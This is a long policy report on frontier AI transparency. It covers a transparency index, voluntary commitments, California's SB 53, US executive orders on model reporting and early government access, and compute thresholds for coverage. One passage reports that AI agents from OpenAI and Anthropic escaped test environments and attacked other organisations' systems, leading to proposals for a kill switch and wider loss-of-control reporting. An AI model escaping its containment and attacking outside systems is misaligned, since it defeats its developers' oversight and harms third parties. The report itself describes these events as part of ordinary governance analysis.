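The Foundation Model Transparency Index, run by researchers at Stanford, Princeton and other universities, measures how open companies are in general. Most of its 100 indicators cover things companies have not promised to disclose. They include the size of a model's training data, the energy used to train it, and whether outsiders tested it before release.

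| Edition | Companies scored | How the researchers got the information | Average score | Highest score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | 10 | Collected what was already public | 37 | 54 |
| May 2024 | 14 | Asked companies to submit reports | 58 | 85 |
| December 2025 | 13 | Asked for reports and compiled six themselves | 41 | 95 |

The rise in 2024 came largely from the change of method. The indicators were the same as in the first edition, but companies could now publish new facts in the reports they submitted, and on average they did so for 16.6 indicators each. For three smaller developers, new facts accounted for about half of their points. So some companies were willing to disclose more when researchers asked them directly and planned to rank the answers.

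Companies later became less willing to submit reports. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) found that 74% of the companies contacted for the 2024 edition agreed to submit reports, but only 30% did for the next edition. Anthropic and Mistral were among those that stopped submitting them.

The fall in 2025 is harder to interpret, because several of the new indicators were stricter. Of the nine companies scored in both years, seven scored lower and two, IBM and Writer, scored higher. Amazon, Anthropic and Google each lost six points or fewer, which the new indicators alone could explain. Meta lost 29 points and OpenAI 14 under the same indicators, so they probably became more secretive relative to their competitors. Mistral lost 37, but part of that may be because it did not submit a report, and companies that prepare their own tend to score considerably higher.

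Among the six companies scored in all three editions, Meta and OpenAI ranked first and second in 2023 and were the bottom two in 2025. AI21 Labs rose from 25 points to 66 over the same period.

### Why compliance was weak

Vague wording is part of the explanation. One White House commitment is to empower "trust and safety teams" and protect children, but it doesn't say what would count as doing either. Wang and colleagues report that their two scorers initially disagreed on about a quarter of the scores, and they attribute much of the disagreement to ambiguity. Vagueness can also raise a company's score. Meta got the point for protecting children because it works with child-safety organisations, although the encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. But many of the Seoul signatories missed their deadline for publishing a framework, even though that commitment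 was clear.

The lack of a penalty for breaking a commitment also matters. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* (2024) cites a report that three of the four developers that had agreed to give the UK government access to models before release had not yet done so. However, the signatories of the White House commitments faced no penalty either, and their scores ranged from 13% to 83%. Fear of embarrassment may partly substitute for a penalty. The five companies in the 2025 transparency index that belong to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association, all scored near the middle. Wan and colleagues suggest that these companies want to avoid a bad ranking but see little to gain from an excellent one.

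Competition may only partly explain what companies choose to hide. They are most secretive about training data and compute, which could help a rival copy their methods. Companies that sell mainly to other businesses disclose the most, perhaps because their customers ask more questions. But OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had the highest scores on the White House commitments, even though they compete as hard as anyone. No study has separated the effect of competition from that of a company's general attitude to openness.

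Better wording would make a voluntary commitment easier to check, but only a rule that binds all companies can reassure each one that its rivals will also disclose.

### What the companies can say for themselves

Some companies disclosed more than they had promised, or disclosed it sooner. Anthropic published a safety policy in September 2023, and OpenAI's *An Update on our Voluntary Commitments and Safety Frameworks* (2025) dates the company's own policy to December 2023. Both policies came months before the Seoul summit called for them. The Seoul commitments only require companies to explain whether outsiders help to assess risk, but Anthropic has let METR publish critical reviews of its risk report. In 2025, IBM disclosed six facts that no other company in the transparency index disclosed.

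Companies also have a reasonable case for flexibility. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that voluntary measures let companies try different approaches and focus on goals other than avoiding legal risk. In 2023 nobody had much experience writing safety frameworks, so a detailed law might have locked in a poor design.

These early disclosures make it less likely that the promises changed what the leading companies did. The effect is clearer among the other companies. Meta, Microsoft and Amazon published their first frameworks in early February 2025, as the Seoul deadline arrived, which suggests that a public promise with a deadline can lead companies to publish sooner.

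### From voluntary practice to law

The White House presented its commitments as a step toward legislation. The text describes them as "designed to advance a generative AI legal and policy regime", and the Biden administration announced at the same time that it would seek a bipartisan law. In the Center for a New American Security's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023), the center's Paul Scharre called them a valuable first step that had to lead to binding regulation. California passed such a law, though Congress did not.

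*California SB 53 September 2025* (AGORA, 2025) opens with the legislature's reasons for acting. The legislature found that the major developers had already made publishing a safety framework an industry best practice, but that "not all developers are providing reporting that is consistent and sufficient". It concluded that reporting had to be mandatory and standardised. The legislature did not go so far as to say that voluntary disclosure had failed, and its finding fits the uneven scores in the compliance studies.

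Much of the statute turns earlier promises into duties:

| What companies promised | What SB 53 requires |
|---|---|
| Publish a safety framework (Seoul) | Large frontier developers must publish a framework and comply with it |
| Give reasons publicly when the approach changes (Seoul) | They must publish material changes and a justification within 30 days |
| Publish a report on each significant new model (White House) | Frontier developers must publish a transparency report by the time they release the model |
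| Explain whether outsiders help to assess risks (Seoul) | Large frontier developers must summarise how far outside evaluators were involved |
| Withhold details that are dangerous or too commercially sensitive (Seoul) | Developers may redact some details, but must normally describe and justify the redaction and keep the original for five years |

SB 53 is narrower than the voluntary commitments in some ways. The White House commitments cover a model's limitations and its effects on fairness and bias. SB 53 requires large developers to summarise catastrophic risks and list some basic facts, such as the languages a model supports, but it does not require them to report on bias. The Seoul signatories also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below their thresholds, but SB 53 does not prohibit developing or deploying such a model.

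It is also unclear whether SB 53 has ended any of the White House commitments. The companies meant to keep them until regulations covered "substantially the same issues", and the text of the commitments does not specify whether a state law on catastrophic risk would count.

Anthropic supported SB 53 and argued that the law would prevent companies from quietly abandoning their commitments as models become more capable or competition intensifies. To comply, it published a new Frontier Compliance Framework and kept its older Responsible Scaling Policy as a separate, voluntary document. OpenAI has also published a Frontier Governance Framework aimed at specific regulatory obligations. Keeping a separate voluntary document lets a company promise more than the law requires, but a promise made only in that document is probably easier to drop.

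### Whether promises prepare for laws or delay them

Voluntary commitments gave legislators a model to copy. CSIS compared nine approaches to frontier AI, including the Seoul commitments, SB 53 and the EU's Code of Practice, and found that all nine called for a safety framework, some form of publication, risk assessment and risk mitigation. By the time California acted, the leading developers had been writing frameworks for two years, which made it hard for them to argue that requiring one was impractical.

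Voluntary commitments may also delay or weaken later laws. Wang and colleagues warn that a public commitment can create the illusion that a company is doing something significant when it has changed nothing, and this could make a law seem less urgent. CSIS thinks the Seoul commitments were probably negotiated with the companies, which would explain why these commitments are among the least demanding of the nine. If legislators start from a text that companies helped to write, they are likely to end up with duties that the companies can already meet.

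There is more evidence that the companies' promises made laws milder than that they delayed legislation. The EU enacted the AI Act a month after the Seoul summit. California enacted SB 53 about 26 months after the first White House commitments, and that is fairly quick for a law on a new technology. The US Congress has been much slower, but it might have been just as slow without the promises.

A newer set of promises could still be used to delay or replace laws. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and six AI companies signed a "Super Intelligence" accord at the White House. IANS's *Pichai backs White House AI safety accord* (2026) describes commitments to internal controls, independent audits and scrutiny by company boards. Kanchwala (2026), in *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord*, notes that the accord is not legally binding. Under its terms, as Basu (2026)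 sums them up in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, companies should press ahead, project optimism and police themselves.

In 2023, there were no state frontier AI laws that a voluntary agreement could displace. Now there are three, and the Trump administration, which wants Congress to override state AI laws, could present the accord as a replacement for companies' existing duties. However, Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* (2026) reports that the White House is considering whether to make the accord binding, in which case it could become the draft of a federal law.

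Outsiders will need to know whether the companies keep their word, and an audit helps only the people who see its results. Qiao, Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2026), in *Frontier AI Safety and Governance*, want countries to coordinate their checks so that anyone can compare companies' safety commitments and track them over time. Wang and colleagues suggest the less demanding step of having each signatory publish, after six months, an account of what it has done about each promise. For the September accord, those accounts would be due at the end of March 2027.

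## Reporting required or requested by executive order

The US government required AI developers to report on their most powerful models 20 months before California enacted SB 53, and did so without a new statute. President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 in October 2023, the Commerce Department sent companies a mandatory survey three months later, and President Trump revoked the order less than a year after that. Three later orders, two from Trump and one from Governor Newsom, also relate to disclosure, but none requires companies to report anything.

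### How a president can compel reports

An executive order is an instruction to government agencies. It can bind a private company only if Congress has passed a law that gives the president or an agency the power to do so. For Order 14110, that law was the Defense Production Act of 1950, which lets the president prepare American industry to supply the national defence. As the Commerce Department noted in the Federal Register (2024), the Act lets the president demand information and reports from anyone "by regulation, subpoena, or otherwise". The demand must help the government administer or enforce the Act, which includes studying what American industry could contribute to defence.

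A 2012 executive order had already delegated this power to the Commerce Department, which delegated it to its Bureau of Industry and Security. The bureau uses it to survey whole industries about matters such as employment, supply chains and finances. It must keep the answers confidential unless the president decides that secrecy would harm the national defence. The reports required by Biden's order would therefore go to the government but not to the public.

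The bureau also had to justify its questions on defence grounds. It argued that makers of aircraft, tanks and missile launchers were already using AI. The government therefore needed to know, the bureau said, which American companies were building the most capable models, whether those models were reliable enough for military equipment, and whether an enemy could disable or manipulate them. It added that the defence industry had to prepare for adversaries who might use AI to develop weapons. This last reason resembles the concerns behind SB 53. It would have been much harder to justify a question about bias in hiring software under the Act.

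The Mercatus Center, a free-market research centre at George Mason University, criticised Biden for basing AI testing and reporting rules on a Cold War defence law. The Act grants broad power to collect information, and the bureau routinely surveys industries. But regular reports with no end date, including safety tests of products sold mainly to civilians, go well beyond an ordinary industrial survey. The bureau responded that it needed an "ongoing assessment" of AI to keep its information up to date.

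### What Order 14110 required

Section 4.2 of the order, printed in the Federal Register (2023), gave the Commerce Department 90 days to start requiring reports from companies that were developing "dual-use foundation models" or showed that they intended to. The order defined these as general-purpose models with at least tens of billions of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) that are good, or could easily be made good, at tasks posing a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. A model counted even if its developer had added safeguards against misuse.

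Developers had to report on three subjects:

- their current and planned training of such models, and how they protected the training from sophisticated attackers
- who owned and held the model weights, and how they protected them from theft
- how the models did in red-team (adversarial) tests, and what the company had done to make the models safer

These duties began earlier in a model's development than SB 53's. A developer had to report a large training run while still planning it, whether or not it intended to release the model. SB 53 does not require developers to tell the state about planned training runs.

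The duty to report test results was limited because, until there was guidance on red-team testing, a company that had not tested for a danger had no result to report. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency, was supposed to write this guidance. Until it did, companies had to report the results of any tests they had run on four dangers: helping people outside governments to obtain biological weapons, finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities, influencing real or virtual events, and self-replication.

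The order also covered anyone who acquired, built or possessed a large computing cluster, even if they trained no models themselves. They had to report the cluster's existence, location and computing power. Officials would then know where a very large training run could take place, even if the developer did not report it.

It is hard to decide in advance whether a model will pose a "serious risk", so the order used amounts of computation as triggers until the Commerce Department could set its own:

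| What had to be reported | Trigger in the order |
|---|---|
| Most models | More than 10^26 operations in training |
| Models trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as DNA | More than 10^23 operations in training |
| Computing clusters | Machines in a single data centre, linked at over 100 gigabits per second, with a theoretical maximum of 10^20 operations per second |

A cluster at the threshold would take 10^6 seconds, or about eleven and a half days, to perform 10^26 operations at its theoretical maximum speed. Real training runs are slower, so they would take longer. The reporting threshold for biological models was a thousand times lower than the general threshold for models.

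In a separate part of section 4.2, Biden directed the Commerce Department to propose rules requiring American cloud companies to report any foreign person who rented their computers to train a large model that could help with cyberattacks. For this, he relied on a different statute, the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, and on a national emergency over cyberattacks that President Obama had declared in 2015.

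### What the Commerce Department collected and proposed

On 26 January 2024, two days before the order's deadline, the bureau sent its compulsory survey to companies it had identified as developing or planning to develop dual-use foundation models. In September 2024 the bureau confirmed that it had collected information through the survey, so the order produced at least one round of reports. The bureau did not name the companies or describe their answers.

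On 11 September 2024 the Bureau of Industry and Security proposed a rule to make the reporting quarterly. A developer planning in April to start a training run of more than 10^26 operations in September would have to email the bureau by 15 April, because the notice had to cover everything planned for the next six months. The bureau would then send detailed questions, which the developer would have 30 days to answer. The developer would have 14 days to fix incomplete answers and seven days to answer any follow-up questions. It would then have to report every quarter until it had confirmed for seven quarters in a row that it had no more large runs or clusters to report.

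The proposed questions covered the three subjects in Biden's order and added a fourth: any other information about the safety and reliability of the models, or about activities or risks that raised national security concerns. The bureau attributed the fourth to section 4.2(a)(i) of the order, but that section lists only the first three. The rule also said the questions "may not be limited to" these subjects. That would have let officials ask about a new danger without writing a new rule, but companies could not have known in advance what they would have to reveal.

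The bureau kept the reporting threshold of 10^26 operations for models but changed the threshold for clusters. It raised the minimum networking speed from 100 to 300 gigabits per second, which would exclude some clusters, and dropped the requirement that all the machines be in one data centre, which could add others. It planned a separate survey for biological models.

The bureau estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the thresholds, and that answering would take them 5,000 hours a year in total. With 15 companies, that is about 333 hours each, or roughly two weeks of one person's work every quarter. This is a small burden for a company that can afford such a training run, though the estimate may be too low given how open-ended the questions were. The bureau noted that the threshold was higher than the training compute of all or virtually all models then in use, so the rule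 would have applied mainly to models that companies were still planning or building.

The comment period closed on 11 October 2024. *Comments to the Bureau of Industry and Security on Proposed Rule* (Omaar, 2024), submitted on behalf of the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, objected to the use of computing thresholds.

The Commerce Department had not finalized the rule when Trump revoked Order 14110 on 20 January 2025. The revocation cancelled the instruction that the rule was meant to carry out. It did not change the Defense Production Act, so a later president could order the same reports again as long as Congress keeps the Act in force.

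### The December 2025 order against state laws

On 11 December 2025, Trump signed his next major order on disclosure, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Executive Order 14365), which was aimed at state governments. It calls for a "minimally burdensome" national policy in place of 50 different state ones.

The order told the Attorney General to set up a task force within 30 days to challenge state AI laws in court. It gave the Commerce Department 90 days to publish a list of "onerous" state laws, including any that may force developers or deployers to disclose or report information in violation of the First Amendment. States with laws on the list would lose access to some federal broadband money.

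Section 6 requires the chairman of the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates broadcasting and telecommunications, to open a proceeding within 90 days of the list's publication. The proceeding must consider whether to adopt a federal reporting and disclosure standard for AI models, which would override conflicting state laws. The order does not require the FCC to adopt a standard, and it does not specify what companies would have to disclose. Section 6 also cites no statute that gives the FCC power over AI models, although the order cites statutes for the tasks it gives to the Commerce Department and the Federal Trade Commission.

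The order also required two White House advisers to draft a recommendation to Congress for a federal law that would override conflicting state laws. The administration published a four-page version on 20 March 2026, according to *Understanding America's AI Action Plan, Part II* (2026) on the blog Tree of Woe. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that by July there was a draft bill, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, with provisions on transparency and on security tests for frontier models.

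An executive order cannot repeal a state law, so SB 53 remained in force. Illinois enacted its own law almost seven months later, despite the threat of lawsuits and lost funding.

### Early access to models

A government can also learn about a model by testing it, instead of relying on results that the developer has chosen and described. Before Trump returned to office, Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to give NIST access to their major new models both before and after release. NIST's AI Safety Institute, which the Trump administration later renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, was responsible for this work. The agreements depended on the companies' consent and not on Order 14110, so revoking the order did not by itself cancel them. However, the Congressional Research Service points out that they did not cover every frontier developer or provide for public access to the results.

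On 2 June 2026, Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), to set up a broader voluntary arrangement. The order told officials to develop a classified test of how well AI models can carry out cyberattacks and other cyber operations. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers can ask the government whether a model qualifies. If it does, they can give the government access for up to 30 days before they release it to other "trusted partners", such as operators of critical infrastructure.

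The administration had asked for 90 days in an earlier draft but dropped it after companies complained of overregulation, according to Defense One (2026). The final order also states that nothing in its section on frontier models authorises a mandatory licence or permit for releasing an AI model.

Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) reports that officials finished the details by the order's deadline at the start of August, after Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft. Those three companies, Meta, Nvidia and others attended a White House meeting on 4 August and agreed to take part, according to Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026). The administration decided to show the document only to participating companies. People briefed on it told Axios that it covers closed models with state-of-the-art abilities and national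 security risks but does not clearly define either phrase, and that it excludes open models, whose weights anyone can download (*Scoop*, 2026).

This makes the arrangement less transparent than Biden's. Both kept companies' disclosures to the government confidential, but anyone could read the thresholds in Order 14110 and comment on the proposed rule. Under Trump's order, a developer may have to ask the government whether its model is covered, and outsiders cannot check whether officials treat competing companies alike.

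It is also unclear how voluntary the arrangement is. On 12 June, ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, and the company had to withdraw them from the market. Two weeks later OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to only a small group of partners, saying the government had requested this. OpenAI launched the model broadly after officials approved the move in July. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) argues from these events that the programme is "voluntary" in name only. Lee's *The US now has a de facto model licensing system* (2026) reached a similar conclusion in late June.

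The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning advocacy group that often criticizes Trump, concedes that the action against Anthropic may have been legitimate. Its argument is persuasive about June, when OpenAI had just seen what could happen to a competitor. The arrangement finished in August may not work the same way, and the secrecy makes this hard to judge. Adam Conner, who wrote the article, was still asking in mid-October which models the arrangement covered (Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*).

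Even if every leading company takes part, the arrangement is narrower than the duty it replaced. Its test covers cyber capabilities, whereas Biden's order also required results on biological weapons and self-replication. It does not require anyone to report planned training runs or the location of computing clusters. Its advantage is that government experts can examine the model themselves. The Congressional Research Service raises the question of whether 30 days is long enough to find the important risks.

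### Governor Newsom's order of September 2026

In California, Governor Newsom used an order to prepare changes to an existing reporting law. He signed it on 18 September 2026, after several incidents in which AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic had escaped from test environments and attacked other organisations' systems. According to Lost Coast Outpost's *Newsom Orders California Agencies to Develop New AI Safety Plans* (2026), two state agencies had until 16 November to recommend how the law could require outside evaluations of AI models, independent checks of the safety frameworks that SB 53 requires, and a "kill switch" for shutting models down in an emergency. They also had to recommend how to widen incident reporting to cover more cases in which developers lose control of a model.

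Some of these ideas come from SB 1047, a bill Newsom vetoed in 2024. The order also directed agencies to speed up work on two new laws about outside evaluators. SB 813 creates a framework for organisations that assess the safety of AI systems, and AB 1405 creates a state register of AI auditors. Neither law requires developers to use these evaluators.

The recommendations came out on 18 November and go well beyond disclosure. The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) lists baseline safety standards set by the state, independent testing throughout training and deployment, wider incident reporting, and a power to order an immediate shutdown in an emergency. The state would also be able to limit AI systems that design their own successors. If the legislature agrees, companies that now write their own safety frameworks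 would have to meet the state's standards.

Four lawmakers have drafted bills based on the recommendations. KQED's *Newsom Plans Executive Order to Fast-Track AI Safety Laws* (2026) reports that Newsom announced on 1 December that he would sign another order the following week so that agencies could start preparing before the bills pass. Officials can do much of this work early, but developers will have no new duties until the legislature votes.

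### Orders compared with statutes

Orders produce results faster than statutes, but only one of these four compelled companies to report.

| Measure | What it requires of companies | First result after signing |
|---|---|---|
| Order 14110, October 2023 | Reports on models and computing clusters | Compulsory survey after 88 days |
| Order 14365, December 2025 | Nothing | Recommendations to Congress after 99 days |
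| Order 14409, June 2026 | Nothing, though they may offer early access | Unpublished framework after about 60 days |
| Newsom's order, September 2026 | Nothing | Recommendations after 61 days |
| SB 53, September 2025 | Public documents and reports to the state | In force after about three months |
| RAISE Act, December 2025 | Public documents and reports to the state | In force after about a year |

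The figures for the two statutes exclude the time it took to pass them. Newsom signed SB 53 exactly a year after he vetoed SB 1047. The EU enacted the AI Act more than three years after the European Commission proposed it in April 2021. Biden only had to sign an order because Congress had passed the necessary law in 1950.

Order 14110 lasted just under 15 months, and less than 12 of those came after the survey went out. That later period was still slightly longer than SB 53 had been in force by early December 2026. But Trump could revoke Biden's order on his own, and did so the day he took office, while repealing SB 53 would take a vote in both houses of California's legislature. A developer that expects the next president to cancel a duty has less reason to hire staff and build systems to comply with it.

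After the revocation on 20 January 2025, American frontier developers had no comparable duty to report to any government in the United States until SB 53 took effect almost a year later. SB 53 only partly replaced the revoked requirements, since it does not require companies to report the locations of large computing clusters.

An order can still influence later laws. The state laws use the same threshold, 10^26 operations, that Biden's order used as a temporary trigger.

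## Which companies and models are covered

The legislators who wrote the frontier AI laws were worried about models that could help someone build a biological weapon, attack computer systems or escape their developer's control. Nobody can test a model for these abilities before it exists, but developers need to know before training whether they will have to publish a safety framework or report incidents. The laws therefore use proxies for danger, mainly the amount of computation used in training.

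Each year, when California's Department of Technology reviews the definitions that determine which companies and models SB 53 covers, it must consider whether a company can tell in advance that a definition applies to it, how hard that is to work out, and whether outsiders can check the answer (AGORA, *California Senate Bill 53*, 2025). In *Trust but Verify*, Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) count the choice of which companies to cover among the early decisions that will shape how California manages AI risk for years.

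### Why the laws count computation

Before training starts, a developer chooses the model's size and the amount of training data and has to reserve the chips, so it knows roughly how many operations the training will take. That number doesn't depend on which safety tests someone picks or who scores them.

Compute also used to be a good guide to a model's ability. According to Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute based AI policies*, pretraining, the first stage, in which a model learns to predict text, made up 90% to 99% of training compute when the EU drafted the AI Act. More compute meant a larger model and more data, which consistently produced a stronger model.

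A high threshold also spares small companies, because large training runs are expensive. Suppose a chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second and rents for $2 an hour, which is roughly right for Nvidia's H100. A run of 10^26 operations would then take about 69 million chip-hours and cost around $140 million. Few start-ups and no ordinary university department could pay for that. A run of 10^25 operations would cost about $14 million, which a well-funded start-up could afford.

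### A worked example

A common approximation for training compute is:

compute = 6 × parameters × training tokens

A token is a word or part of a word. For each token, the model uses each parameter in one multiplication and one addition. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more operations per parameter. The formula applies to dense models, which use all their parameters on every token. Many recent models use only some of their parameters for each token, and for those models only the active parameters count.

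Take a dense model with 5 × 10^11 parameters (500 billion) and 3.3 × 10^13 training tokens (33 trillion):

6 × (5 × 10^11) × (3.3 × 10^13) = 9.9 × 10^25

The result is 1% below SB 53's threshold of 10^26 operations. Suppose the developer then uses another 5 × 10^24 on reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and training rewards its successes. SB 53 counts later training as well as the original run, so the total rises to 1.04 × 10^26 and the model becomes a frontier model.

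If the developer planned the reinforcement learning from the beginning, it became a frontier developer when training started, because the definition includes companies that *intend* to use enough compute. If it releases the model before the reinforcement learning, it does not have to publish a transparency report until it releases the later version.

SB 53 does not mention the compute used to produce training data. A developer could train a large model with 3 × 10^26 operations, use it to write training text, and then train a small model on that text with 2 × 10^25 operations. This technique, a form of distillation, can pass on much of the large model's ability. On a plain reading of SB 53, only the 2 × 10^25 operations count toward the small model's total. Epoch AI notes that rules often leave out such methods, even though the methods can use a lot of compute and make models much stronger.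 By contrast, recital 111 of the EU's AI Act includes synthetic data generation in the total.

### Where each law draws the line

The three state laws share one compute threshold, while the EU has two lower ones.

| Law | Which models | Which companies |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53 (California) | More than 10^26 operations | Any developer of such a model, with more duties above $500 million in annual revenue |
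| RAISE Act (New York) | More than 10^26 operations | Large frontier developers, above $500 million in annual revenue, have the main duties |
| SB 315 (Illinois) | More than 10^26 operations | Large frontier developers, above $500 million in annual revenue, have the main duties |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | As a guide, more than 10^23 operations and the ability to generate text, speech, images or video | Any provider, whatever its revenue |
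| EU AI Act, models with systemic risk | More than 10^25 operations, or designation by the European Commission | Any provider, whatever its revenue |

The 10^23 figure comes from guidelines that the Commission published in July 2025. Providers of models that meet it must provide documentation and a summary of their training data. The 10^25 figure is in the Act itself and triggers the heavier duties on evaluation, risk, security and incidents. A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of its model meeting the 10^25 figure, or of learning that it will. The provider can argue that its model is an exception, and Kodama and Chen call the resulting exemption a waiver.

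The model in the worked example would therefore be at almost ten times the EU's higher threshold even before reinforcement learning, but SB 53 would not yet apply to it.

The American laws focus on the company that trains the model. CSIS points out that SB 53 and the RAISE Act place obligations only on developers, whereas SB 1047 would also have bound auditors and companies that supply computing power. A start-up that adapts someone else's frontier model does not become a frontier developer under SB 53 unless its own training uses, or will use, enough compute to meet the threshold.

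Some critics of new federal proposals think the EU's threshold is too low for the United States. In October 2026 David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, attacked a draft bill that he attributed to Anthropic and that would classify models trained with more than 10^25 operations as frontier models. He wrote on X that some of its ideas could be reasonable for true frontier companies, but that it would eventually "sweep in most of Silicon Valley". The rental cost of a 10^25 run gives his argument some support, but a bill could easily meet his objection by adding a revenue test, as California did.

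### Duties on companies and duties on models

SB 53 applies a revenue test to companies and a compute test to models. The revenue test includes a company's affiliates, so a large firm cannot avoid the test by putting its AI laboratory in a subsidiary with no sales. A company becomes a frontier developer by training one model above the compute threshold, but most of its duties cover only the models above that threshold.

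Whether reporting duties apply to a whole company or only to particular models matters for a company that has many models. If they applied to the company, one training run above 10^26 operations would oblige it to report on all its general-purpose models, including small ones and ones it keeps for internal use. This would add paperwork for models that pose little danger. If they apply only to models above the threshold, the company can leave out all its others, however capable.

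California considered a broader version of its bill. According to a California State Assembly analysis, amendments removed models below the compute threshold and raised the revenue test from $100 million to $500 million. The legislature acknowledged in its findings that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may pose significant catastrophic risk in the future and that "additional legislation may be needed at that time".

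Governor Newsom had made a similar point a year earlier when he vetoed SB 1047, arguing that smaller, specialised models might be as dangerous as the expensive ones the bill covered. He then signed SB 53 with the same 10^26 threshold. Any false sense of security the threshold creates does less harm in a transparency law than in one that sets safety standards, but SB 53 could still miss dangerous smaller models.

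### Strong models below the threshold

The strongest evidence against the 10^26 threshold comes from Anthropic, a company it is meant to cover. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (4 December 2026), Jared Kaplan wrote that most of the Claude models Anthropic released that year had used fewer than 10^26 operations in training, including some that had advanced the frontier of AI capabilities. Kaplan is Anthropic's chief science officer, so he has access to the real figures.

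SB 53 counts compute used for reinforcement learning, so it matters whether his total includes it. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, reports that Anthropic's Sam McCandlish confirmed that the total does include it. The post also quotes Kaplan as writing that in many cases the models used "considerably less" than 10^26. Most of Anthropic's 2026 models therefore appear to fall outside SB 53's definition of a frontier model, unless the state decides to count compute that Anthropic left out, such as compute for generating training data.

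Suppose Anthropic has trained at least one model above the threshold, which makes it a large frontier developer. The text of SB 53 would then treat its smaller models as follows:

| Duty | Does it apply to a model below 10^26? |
|---|---|
| Publish a transparency report at release | No |
| Include the model in the safety framework | No, though the company may choose to |
| Send the state summaries of catastrophic risk from internal use | No |
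| Report critical safety incidents | No, the law only encourages it |
| Make no materially false statements about catastrophic risk | Not for statements about that model alone |
| Make no materially false statements about complying with the safety framework | Yes, if the company has included the model |

SB 53 bans misleading statements about catastrophic risk from a developer's *frontier models* (fifth row), so a company could exaggerate the safety of a model below the threshold without breaking that rule. Other laws against deception might still apply.

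None of the statute would apply to a company with no model above 10^26 operations, whatever its revenue. This seemed unlikely when developers appeared to need far more compute to compete. If Kaplan is right, a company could train a model near the frontier and deliberately stay below the threshold, by stopping at 9.9 × 10^25 operations or by moving some of the work into producing data.

The disclosure does not show that Anthropic is avoiding the law. The company supported SB 53 and continues to publish system cards. Kaplan also said "most," which leaves room for exceptions. Vladimir Nesov, replying to backslashN, thinks the statement is consistent with Mythos and Fable, Anthropic's most capable models, having used more than 10^26 operations. If they did, SB 53 still covers the models that matter most now. But next year's methods may produce equally capable models with less compute. If Fable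 took 3 × 10^26 operations and better methods cut the compute needed to a third, an equally capable model would take only 10^26, and SB 53 covers only models that used more than that.

The EU's compute threshold is safer for now because it is a tenth of SB 53's. A model trained with 5 × 10^25 operations is not subject to SB 53's duties but is well inside the EU's heavier tier.

The law could keep the compute test for identifying companies but drop it for deciding which of their models to report on. To limit the paperwork, it could exempt any model that is clearly weaker than one the company has already reported on. Dropping the test for models would close the gap for Anthropic's smaller models, but the law would still not cover a company that never trains a model above the threshold.

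The recommendations that the Governor of California announced in November go further and include baseline standards that "all AI companies must follow". If lawmakers take "all" literally, the compute test would no longer determine who has to meet those standards, and lawmakers would need another way to avoid burdening a three-person start-up with rules meant for OpenAI.

### How many models are above each line

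Epoch AI, a research nonprofit, had identified more than 30 models trained with over 10^25 operations by June 2025. It estimates that far fewer exceed the American threshold of 10^26. The highest estimate, according to Our World in Data, is about 9.4 × 10^26 operations for GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026. The seven models with the highest estimates all come from OpenAI, xAI, Meta or Google.

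These counts are probably too low, since about half of the models that Epoch AI classes as notable have no compute figure, and many of those are the newest leading ones. Most of the available figures are also outside estimates. According to Our World in Data's *Notable AI models*, Epoch AI uses a developer's own number when there is one and otherwise estimates compute from details such as which chips the developer used and for how long. Such an estimate depends on how fully the chips were used. If an outsider assumes that they ran at 60% of their maximum speed and the true figure was 30%, the estimate will be twice the true amount.

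Public estimates of Claude's training compute have typically been too high, according to Kaplan. Nesov, for example, had guessed that Anthropic's Opus 4 models took about 3 × 10^26 operations, but after Kaplan's post he halved his estimate of the hardware behind them. An error of this size can put a model on the wrong side of the compute threshold.

A developer can easily check a model's training compute in advance, but California officials and others outside the company cannot easily verify it. SB 53 requires the transparency report to include a model's release date and the languages it supports, but not its training compute. A developer that decides its model is just below the threshold does not have to tell the state or show its calculation.

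The threshold also becomes outdated in two opposite ways. The compute used to train notable models has grown about 4.3-fold a year since 2010, or tenfold roughly every 19 months. Orrick's *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) warns that this growth could push more developers over the threshold, including some behind the frontier. Meanwhile, better methods let developers build strong models below it. *Accuracy increases with estimated training compute* (Denain, 2025) found that models with more training compute scored higher on two benchmarks, but also that recent models such as DeepSeek-R1 beat older ones trained with the same amount. Raising the threshold would exempt some weaker models but miss more of the efficient ones, and lowering it would do the reverse.

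### Revenue and research spending

Bommasani and colleagues preferred compute to other measures of what a model costs to build, but advised combining it with other tests. Revenue is the easiest measure to verify because accountants and tax authorities already check it. A company cannot lower its revenue much without giving up sales, and SB 53 makes revenue harder to hide by including affiliates. Inflation slowly makes a fixed dollar amount outdated. SB 1047 addressed this by adjusting its dollar amounts every year, according to AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)*.

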